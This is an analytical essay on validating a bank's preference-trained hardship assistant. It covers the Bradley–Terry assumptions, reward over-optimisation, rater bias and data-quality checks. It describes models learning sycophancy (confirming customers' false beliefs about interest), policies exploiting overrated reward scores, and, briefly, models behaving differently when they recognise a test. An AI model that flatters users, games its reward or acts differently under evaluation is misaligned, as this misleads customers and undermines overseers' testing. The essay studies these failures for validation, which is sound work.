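The exchange is sensible, but it suits the hardship assistant less well than a credit model. Repeatability is a poor safeguard against a consistent fault, since an assistant that omits the interest in 99% of its replies is very repeatable. Strong preference training can also make replies both more uniform and worse. The bank would also need a performance measure on which the assistant clearly beats a fixed menu of hardship options.

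Pérez-Cruz and colleagues limit the waiver to models with a small gap in explainability, and a large language model's gap isn't small. They conclude that foundation models may be limited to low-risk activities because banks don't know how these models were trained. Their paper therefore supports the general idea of accepting tests in place of explanations, but only weakly supports doing so for an assistant that advises people in financial trouble.

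### The inputs nobody tried

A behavioural test gives direct evidence only about the inputs the validator tried. The hardship bank might test five loan types, eight reasons for hardship, ten ways of wording the question and four points in a conversation. Running each of the 1,600 combinations 100 times would produce 160,000 replies, which would take one person almost 2,700 hours to read at one minute each. The tests would still not cover a customer who asks whether to empty her retirement account.

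All validation has this limitation to some extent. The bank had not tested its credit scorecard on every possible debt ratio either. But the scorecard's formula guarantees that applicants with ratios of 35% and 36% get almost the same default probability, so a validator who has checked it at several points can reasonably infer the results in between. Nothing guarantees that a language model will treat similar inputs similarly. In the borrower experiment, changing the wording changed the error rate even though the facts and rules stayed the same. That result shows why behavioural tests are needed, but it also makes them harder to rely on, since good results on one wording may not carry over to another.

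Supporters reply that testing should continue after launch, when real customers supply the inputs. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) describes a language model that checks a sample of an assistant's messages against a list of assertions and sends doubtful messages to a person. It concludes that banks should shift their emphasis from validation before launch to continuous monitoring. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also recommend monitoring, because testing before launch can only reduce uncertainty about behaviour that someone foresaw. Monitoring would probably find the retirement-account question eventually, but only after some customers had received the answer. Monitoring also helps because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

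### Whether tests can establish conceptual soundness

Behavioural tests satisfy part of the conceptual soundness requirement, since SR 26-2 counts developmental testing as evidence and doesn't require theory for every model. Changing the wording of a prompt and measuring the effect is also a form of sensitivity analysis.

But SR 26-2 also covers the developer's assumptions, judgements and choice of data, and test conversations cannot show whether the vendor had good reasons for choosing its raters. A bank that relies on tests alone is substituting them for this part of the guidance. It is free to do so in the United States, because SR 26-2 is not binding and excludes generative AI, but it should state the substitution in the validation report.

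Most of the proposals for testing whole systems don't go that far. Payzun and colleagues keep model design as one of their five headings, though they apply it mainly to choices the bank makes. *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (iason, 2026) summarises a January 2026 paper from the Alan Turing Institute that also proposes governing the whole workflow. According to the summary, many design choices in generative AI are rules of thumb without strong theoretical support, and developers must explicitly justify them, including the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The hardship bank can justify choosing a vendor's model, but it can't justify the vendor's training choices unless the vendor explains them.

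A validator who tests behaviour without a theory of the model still needs theory to justify the tests. The validator has to argue that the test conversations resemble what customers will write, that the list of bad outcomes is complete, and that good replies in the tests make good replies elsewhere likely. These are assumptions about design and data selection, and another validator should be able to challenge them. Some knowledge of the preference training also makes it easier to list the bad outcomes.

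These assumptions are easiest to defend when the application is narrow. If the hardship assistant could only choose among twelve replies approved by the bank's lawyers, each including the interest cost, it could not offer a fee waiver that doesn't exist. It could still harm a customer by choosing the wrong reply, but the validator could test it fairly thoroughly without knowing anything about the vendor's raters. But the bank would lose much of the flexibility it licensed a language model for, and a customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for an employee.

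## Does learning from human choices rest on a sound theory?

A validator checking the theory behind the car-loan scorecard could question both its explanation about household budgets and its formula. Preference training also has both. Its explanation is that some answers are better than others and raters can usually tell which. Its formula, Bradley–Terry, predicts raters' choices from the difference between two answers' scores.

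Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions that lead to this formula:

- Each answer to a prompt has a single fixed value.
- Each rater sees that value with a personal error added, and picks the answer that looks better.
- The difference between a rater's errors on two answers follows a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and every pair of answers.

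The exact shape of the curve matters little, since a normal distribution would give nearly the same formula. It matters much more whether each answer has a single value and whether raters differ only by random error.

The formula was also easier to justify in its older uses. Statisticians apply it to sports teams that play many matches, and the website Chatbot Arena uses it to rank AI models by having the public compare their answers in pairs. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. In preference training, an answer often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer the answer's score from its resemblance to other answers. The training methods come from control engineering, where, as Lambert and colleagues point out, success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. It was reasonable in that field to assume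 that a higher score meant better behaviour.

### Whether one score per answer is enough

If every reply has one score, how often raters prefer reply A to reply B and B to C determines how often they should prefer A to C. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each of which corresponds to a score difference of 1. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no three scores can fit all three percentages.

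In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in Chatbot Arena votes. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could represent it. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5%, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

The assumption is false for these votes, but not by much. Replacing the actual vote shares with the best-fitting scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after adjusting for chance, compared with the one bit in a coin toss. Pooling votes from many people on many subjects can also create cycles even when each person is consistent. Xing scored whole models, so single answers could fit the formula better or worse.

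A small average misfit can still hide a serious one. Xing suggests that raters have limited attention, so a close vote can mean either that the answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both as a small difference in quality. One of Xing's numerical examples can be applied to the hardship assistant. Suppose there are three replies to the customer who has lost her job. From best to worst, they are a full reply that explains the deferral and the interest in a long paragraph, a short reply that is kind but omits the interest, and a curt reply that tells her to phone the bank.

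| Comparison | Raters who prefer the better reply | Share predicted by the best-fitting scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full against short | 60% | 47% |
| Full against curt | 60% | 73% |
| Short against curt | 88% | 75% |

In each comparison, most raters choose the better reply. Yet the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for the full reply, 1.11 for the short one and 0 for the curt one, so training would favour the short reply, which omits the interest. The short reply scores highest because raters see at once that it is kinder than the curt one, while many skim the full reply's long paragraph.

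More votes from the same hurried raters would measure the same three percentages more precisely but would not correct the ranking. A vendor could detect the problem by having 100 raters judge each of the three pairs. The log-odds around the cycle should sum to zero, but here they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, nearly five standard deviations from zero. Ordinary preference data seldom allow this test, because a vendor that compares each answer only once has no cycles to check.

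*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the formula is wrong, the fit gives the scores whose predictions come closest to raters' actual choices, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The vendor's decision about which answers to compare therefore affects the scores, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

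Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the formula fits perfectly if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. For example, a developer might label every answer from a strong model as preferred and every answer from a weak model as rejected. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. If both models usually omit the interest, the reward model is unlikely to penalise the omission much, and a validator who tested only the fit would miss the problem. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence here than for a scorecard, where the data at least record real defaults.

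### Raters who change their minds

Raters sometimes change their choices when they judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

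This result is compatible with the theory, although it looks bad for it. A rater who picks the same answer with probability 80% on each occasion, independently, will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The result contradicts only the version of the theory in which each rater's error is fixed, and the theory's formula still follows if the error varies from day to day. The study is also small, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

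The difference between strong and slight preferences is more useful to a validator. A developer who reduces ratings to "A" or "B" before training discards information about which choices are least reliable.

### Pooling raters who know different things

Random errors tend to cancel out when a developer pools many raters' choices, but differences in knowledge do not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's expertise, income or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that when raters differ in such ways, and the developer compares all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

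Suppose now that 60% of raters rank the same three replies short, full, curt. The other 40% know about loans and rank them full, curt, short, because they think a reply with no information is better than a misleading one.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 40% against short, 100% against curt | 70% |
| Short | 60% against full, 60% against curt | 60% |
| Curt | 0% against full, 40% against short | 20% |

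The full reply comes first, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developer had left out the curt reply, the short one would have won by 60% to 40%. The Borda count helps the customer here, but only because the options included a reply that nobody wanted to send. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer the short reply had falsely ranked the full one last, the short one would have come first.

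Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. Something similar could happen if most of a vendor's raters had never struggled to repay a loan.

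Pooling is harmless if hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters. Differences in expertise don't affect every answer equally, because expertise mainly changes how a rater views answers that contain mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

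### From a 57% preference to a 94% error rate

Suppose the vendor's raters compare two replies to the question "Will I pay more if I defer?" One correctly explains that interest keeps accruing. The other states confidently that it stops during a deferral. Lay people make up 80% of the raters and choose the confident wrong reply 70% of the time. Experts make up the other 20% and choose it 5% of the time. The pooled share that prefers the wrong reply is

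0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57%

The reward model scores the wrong reply ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28 higher than the right one. It fits the data exactly, because it predicts that 57% of raters will choose the wrong reply and 57% do. OpenAI's test, which leaves out one of five groups of raters, would not reveal a problem either if every group had the same mix of lay people and experts.

If the policy starts by giving each reply half the time, its behaviour after ideal training depends on the penalty's strength, β. With β at 1, customers get the wrong reply 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of the wrong reply are exp(0.28 / 0.1), or about 17 to 1, and customers get it 94% of the time.

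Nobody would approve this policy. The experts nearly always rejected the wrong reply, and the lay raters would presumably have rejected it too if they had known the facts. Yet each training step worked as designed, so a validator who checked only the reward model's fit and the training algorithm would find no fault.

The result is also very sensitive to who the raters were:

| Experts among the raters | Raters who prefer the wrong reply | Customers who get it, β = 1 | Customers who get it, β = 0.1 |
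| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 57% | 57% | 94% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 40% | 44% | 44% | 8% |

Doubling the share of experts changes the policy from nearly always wrong to usually right. A validator who knew the mix of raters and the value of β could run this calculation as an ordinary sensitivity analysis, but can't tell which row describes the vendor's model if either number is missing.

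The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the wrong reply only 10% of the time, training raises this to 13% with β at 1 and 65% with β at 0.1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the trained model reproduces the share of raters who prefer each answer only if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. They warn of "preference collapse", in which minority opinions have almost no effect on the trained model, and propose a different penalty that makes the model match raters' shares. In their experiments, this penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% to 41%.

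A policy that matched the raters' choices would suit a question of taste, such as which drink to suggest. It wouldn't help much here, because the bank wants its assistant to say correctly whether interest accrues, and such a policy would still give the wrong reply to 57% of customers.

### Training too hard against the score

In the example above, the reward model correctly predicted the raters' preferences. When its predictions are wrong, training makes the policy produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates. Lenders have a similar problem when brokers learn what raises an applicant's score.

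Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

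They used two methods of optimisation. In the simpler one, best-of-*n*, the policy writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gain in the large model's score followed the formula

*R* = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the average log-ratio between the two, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. In that experiment, the penalty β worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the best result at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

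Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports nearly the same curve for DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. They conclude that a developer should let the average log-ratio grow only in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

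All three experiments used a model as the judge, so they are good evidence that over-optimisation happens but not of how much it harms real customers. Based on these experiments, a validator could request a graph of an independent measure of quality against distance from the starting model, with the released version marked, because a version beyond the point where quality peaks would be hard to justify.

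This matters more for the vendor's training than for what the bank is likely to do. Picking the best of four drafts moves the average log-ratio by only about 0.6, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000. It could still hide the interest from most customers, as in the earlier example, because the raters really did prefer the reply that left it out.

### Whether interpretability can replace the missing theory

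SR 26-2 suggests interpretability measures as a practical alternative where theory is hard to evaluate. Some interpretability work on reward models produces results that look much like a scorecard. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model trained on 160,800 public comparisons from Anthropic. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark which of 19 features each answer had, then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature was worth. A harmless answer scored 2.09 points more than an otherwise similar harmful one. Before the model was trained on these comparisons, being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points.

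Eloquence was worth 0.81 points, enough under the Bradley–Terry formula to turn an even choice into a 69% preference. A validator could reasonably ask why eloquence should count for so much in a conversation about debt. With access to the vendor's reward model, the validator could also add a feature such as "mentions that interest accrues". A negative coefficient on that feature would be direct evidence that training discourages the disclosure.

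Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the reward model scored the answer the human had rejected above the one the human had chosen. The human was not necessarily right in those cases. On pairs that the reward model got "wrong" both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to contradict the human choice, which is worrying for an assistant meant to reassure people without misleading them.

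The list of features does not need to be very long. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 raters explained their choices by picking from a list of possible reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 90% of their explanations. But the reasons people pick from a list may not be the ones that swayed them.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) build some of the features into the reward model: the answer's length and toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how closely it matches the prompt. The models improved from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Oprea and Bâra then used SHAP and LIME to examine individual scores, and concluded that the models respond more to safe and supportive framing in context than to isolated keywords. This is plausible, but the PRA's doubts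 about both tools apply here too.

A bank that can't see the reward model might ask the assistant to explain its replies. The borrower experiment by Garcia-Lorite and Merino is a reason for caution. When the model answered "High risk" before calculating the debt ratio, the written calculation can't have produced that answer. A validator can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the assistant says it offered a two-month deferral because the customer has missed no payments, the validator can add a missed payment and see whether the offer changes. An unchanged offer would suggest that the explanation was wrong, unless the policy allows the deferral either way.

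Interpretability is therefore useful for finding faults but much weaker as a replacement for theory. Knowing that a reward model favours eloquence gives the bank no reason to think that the model should favour it. The regression also finds only features that someone thought to list, and it describes the reward model rather than the policy. In the 57% example, even a perfect explanation of the reward model would have shown only a slight preference for the wrong reply, and the validator would still have needed β to predict the 94%.

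### Replies from defenders

Sun and colleagues defend preference training by arguing that a reward model only needs to put replies in the correct order, even if their scores are wrong. The developer can then find the best reply even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. They show that an ordinary classifier can learn the order too, and they compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Their argument works well for a developer who simply picks the top-scoring reply, but less well for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of the difference between scores determines how far the policy moves. It doesn't help when the order itself is wrong, as with the reply about interest.

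Another defence is that the formula is a useful approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. Its developers look for inconsistent comparisons and correct them or reduce their weight before training. The small average misfit that Xing found supports this defence. But a validator should ask to see the changed comparisons, because some of the inconsistency may come from experts who disagree with everyone else for good reason. A better fit after these changes would not by itself show that the formula is sound, since a bank could also improve a scorecard's fit by deleting surprising defaults from the data.

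Developers can also use richer models:

- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model and tests it on cyclic preferences. The cycles were constructed by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, so they are not evidence of how often real raters produce them.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's quality as a range of possible values, with Bradley–Terry as a special case.
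- Siththaranjan and colleagues also predict a range of scores, so that a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. When they judged each reply by the low end of its range, this fell to 13%, with a loss of about two percentage points in accuracy on helpfulness.

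The last approach would suit the hardship assistant. If experts and lay raters disagree about a reply, the low end of its range may be poor even when its average is good. But the correct reply may also have a wide range, because most lay raters rejected it. The method can show that raters disagree but not who is right. Pairwise choices may not reveal that there are two kinds of rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but a developer who splits them into pairs and pools them loses that information. The simplest remedy is for the vendor to record which raters are experts and give their choices more weight on questions of fact.

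The broadest defence of preference training is that banks already use machine-learning models with little theory behind them, such as fraud detection models, and that SR 26-2 does not require theory for every model. Demanding a full theory of preference training while accepting a fraud model without one would be inconsistent.

That is a fair objection to rejecting preference-trained models for lack of theory alone. But the fraud model learns from payments that investigators or customers identified as fraudulent, and the bank can check its later predictions against the same kind of record. If the model has learned a false pattern, this check usually exposes the errors within weeks or months. A reward model learns from choices, and checking it against more choices by similar raters would confirm the 57% but would not reveal that the preferred reply was false.

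## Is the preference data good enough?

When a reward model favours a false reply because most raters didn't know the facts, the fault is in the data, which supervisors already expect banks to question. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say testing a model may include a critical assessment of the quality and relevance of its data. They also list data selection among the choices a validator assesses.

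For a credit scorecard, quality means that loans recorded as defaults really were defaults. Relevance means that the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own, and selection concerns which loans the developer kept and why. All three apply to preference data, but quality is much harder to check. A validator can compare a recorded default with the loan file, but has no similar record of whether a rater really thought reply A was better.

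### Choices with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known for about sixty years that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to preference data. An earlier version was released in April 2026 as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. *Position* distinguishes four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a public data set in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, one rater scored the same reply more than once.

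| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A confusing task or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
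| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

A rater with no view on how a bank should describe a deferral still has to pick one of the two replies, and the record of that pick looks the same as the record of a considered choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. The 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so these proportions don't describe the whole data set. The classification was a matter of judgement, and 18 of the cases involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk.

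The eight cases about factual questions are more relevant to a bank. One rater gave an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache 89 points once and 15 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because the question has a correct answer and the reply was good. The rater may not have known whether the explanation was right. If so, a better-informed rater would solve the problem.

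Preference data can pass consistency tests and still be faulty. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive. The second rater will choose the warmer reply to a customer who has lost her job, and will make the same choice a month later. To detect this, someone has to ask raters how they understood the instructions.

### What the 18.6% figure measures

The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from another data set, *PluriHarms* (2026), which has 150 prompts with 100 ratings each. Raters scored how harmful each request to an AI was, from 0 to 100, but did not compare pairs of replies, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference data.

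The analysis had four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance they would expect in a random set of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent.
3. They split the raters into two halves at the median ratio.
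4. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They drew from all raters, then from each half separately.

Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing inconsistent raters therefore probably changed the label for closer to one prompt in nine than one in five, and it required removing half of the raters. *PluriHarms* also favoured prompts likely to divide people, and the labels on such prompts are easier to flip than most.

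The measure of consistency also has a weakness, because prompts on the same theme can range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives every privacy question 80 points will look consistent, while one who gives the harmless questions 10 and the dangerous ones 90 may look inconsistent despite reading more carefully.

This also makes another finding less worrying for a validator. The consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not random noise around a shared view. But part of that gap may come from raters who score whole topics severely without distinguishing between prompts.

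A simpler test by Ghafouri and colleagues is more convincing. It used three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a question about Goldman Sachs executives' education, but 22% for one about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for one about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but raters seem less reliable when the wording is technical, as loan terms often are.

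### What the SEAL audit found in the pairs

Revel and colleagues audited the kind of data developers train on and found that the trained reward model contradicted the human choice in 26% of all pairs. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of wrong labels, and the paper's abstract adds to the confusion by linking it to pairs where a language model disagreed with the human.

They scored every pair with the reward model from before and after training on these comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the replies, and the last column covers the pairs where it picked one reply over the other.

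| When the reward model's ranking matched the human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

The last two rows add up to the 26% in question. The same number in the second row is a coincidence.

When a reward model's ranking doesn't match a human's choice, the human may have chosen badly, the model may be poor, or the replies may be about equally good. Even a perfect reward model would contradict many individual choices. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair of replies, that rate would imply a split of 84% to 16%, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A perfect model, which always picked the majority's reply, would then contradict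 16% of choices.

Near ties probably explain much of the 26%. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the replies apart either.

The reward model was also part of the problem. Oprea and Bâra used the same data set and got better results by adding features such as length, which shows that plain models had missed patterns in the choices. But a pattern that helps predict choices does not always indicate quality, since raters may like long replies for bad reasons.

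A validator could start with the 18% of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the human both before and after training. An expert could read a sample of them to find out how many of the human choices were wrong, which neither the reward model nor GPT-4 Turbo can establish.

### How preference data can reward flattery

Some faults in the data make raters' choices easier to predict. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, a model can learn sycophancy, the tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that several commercial assistants did this. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), Sharma's team also analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

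The way developers collect comparisons may contribute to sycophancy. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. A rater who writes "Interest stops during a deferral, right?" and believes that it does has a reason to prefer the answer "yes". A different rater would help only if that person didn't share the misconception. Lambert also lists biases towards long replies, certain formatting and strong openings. The biases towards length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

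Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out that mild training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on how often the starting model agrees.

Suppose 62% of raters prefer the reply that confirms the customer's false belief about interest, which gives it a score 0.5 higher than the correction. With one reply of each kind, ideal training gives these results:

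| Starting model confirms the false belief | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of the time | 64% | 99% |
| 10% of the time | 23% | 94% |
| 1% of the time | 3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident of the right answer. The middle column supports this, but the last column shows that strong training can overwhelm even a starting model that was right 99% of the time.

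When training is strong, average scores are also a poor guide to sycophancy. Even if replies that agree with a false claim score lower on average, a few with very high scores can make the model more sycophantic. A validator with access to the reward model should therefore sample many replies to each false claim and check the highest scores as well as the mean.

Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They deliberately added bias in some experiments, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often ordinary data trigger it. This problem does occur in commercial products, though. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was overly flattering.

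Their remedy is to subtract just enough from the scores of agreeing replies to stop training from increasing sycophancy. With this remedy, the hardship assistant would still confirm false beliefs as often as its starting model did.

### Raters who were never asked about loans

Accurate data can still be unsuitable for a bank. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* says that the data should represent the products and customers for which the bank will use the model. If they don't, the bank should assess the effect, treat the model as more uncertain and tell the model's users about the limitation. The bank should also document and validate any proxy it uses in place of missing data.

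General-purpose preference data are a weak proxy for what a customer in financial trouble needs. A rater comparing two replies about a deferral would rarely have the bank's policy, so couldn't tell whether a two-month deferral was correct. The rater probably hasn't just lost a job, and may finish a long reply that a frightened customer would stop reading after the first reassuring sentence. Under consumer law, a reply can also mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate, and a rater without training in the subject has little reason to notice the omission.

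The data may also contain very few relevant comparisons. If one in 500 of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts had concerned debt problems, the reward model would have learned about the subject from only 66 prompts. A validator with the records could count the relevant prompts.

General data can still be useful to the bank. If a model learns from raters to write clearly and follow instructions, it will probably do the same when the subject is loans. The bank can supply its own facts through policy documents. The data are least relevant where the model has to decide what matters, such as whether to mention a cost that the customer didn't ask about. A sensible validation report would assess the data's relevance separately for each of these behaviours.

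The bank could also collect comparisons itself. Three employees who handle hardship cases could each judge the same 500 pairs of replies. At three minutes a pair, this would take them about 75 hours in total. The data set would be small for training but large enough to estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often the employees prefer the fuller reply.

Customer ratings would be cheaper, and many applications already collect them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They would also come from the right people. But a customer who has just learned that she can skip two payments may press thumbs-up long before she notices the extra $210.

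### Checks for a validator with access

Most banks will not get a vendor's preference records, but a vendor could run the following checks and share the results.

The cheapest check is to ask raters to judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first judgment and the repeat. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings costs $250 at 50 cents each, or 5% of the budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error for a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time is nine percentage points. The check will usually catch someone who is guessing, but it can't reliably distinguish a good rater from an average one.

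Consistent raters can still be wrong, so the validator also needs experts. The experts could rejudge 400 of the vendor's comparisons on consumer credit without seeing the original choices. Two experts should judge each pair, because how often they disagree with each other shows how much disagreement to expect from lay raters. The validator should also interview some of the original raters about what they took "helpful" to mean.

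Records of raters' backgrounds can show whether any of them knew consumer lending or had struggled with debt. They are less useful for predicting who will be careful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency.

Raters' working conditions may also affect the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged stress, perhaps from reviewing disturbing material, could judge replies differently, and that the trained model might then offer unusually strong emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data yet. If the records include times, a validator could look for this effect by comparing raters' choices early and late in a shift.

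The most direct check is to retrain the reward model without the records that experts questioned. In the earlier two-reply example, the warmer reply scored 1 point higher than the one that mentions the interest. Suppose the gap falls to 0.4 after retraining. With β at 0.5, ideal training would give the warmer reply to 60% of customers instead of 83%. The vendor should also retrain after removing the same number of records at random, to check that the change isn't due to having less data.

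Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. In their results, removing those raters also removed the more lenient ones, so a validator should check which opinions are lost along with the inconsistent ratings.

### When noisy choices are good enough

Developers can argue that preference data don't need to be clean. OpenAI's raters often disagreed with each other, yet raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in most comparisons. It also does little harm when a rater picks the worse of two answers that would have served the user about equally well.

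This is a good argument when errors are independent and equally likely to favour either reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that such errors tend to average out as the data set grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not.

Suppose 60% of raters would prefer the reply that mentions interest if they read both replies carefully, but raters skim one comparison in five. If they choose at random when they skim, that reply's share falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. It still wins, and the vendor can make up for the weaker signal by collecting about 56% more comparisons. If they always choose the warmer reply when they skim, the share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and the reply that mentions interest loses. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is already half a percentage point, so collecting more would only make the vendor more confident in the wrong ranking.

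Errors that raters share are also harder to average out, even when those errors have no consistent direction. If the errors of 40 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging their judgements reduces the error only about as much as averaging the judgements of eight independent raters.

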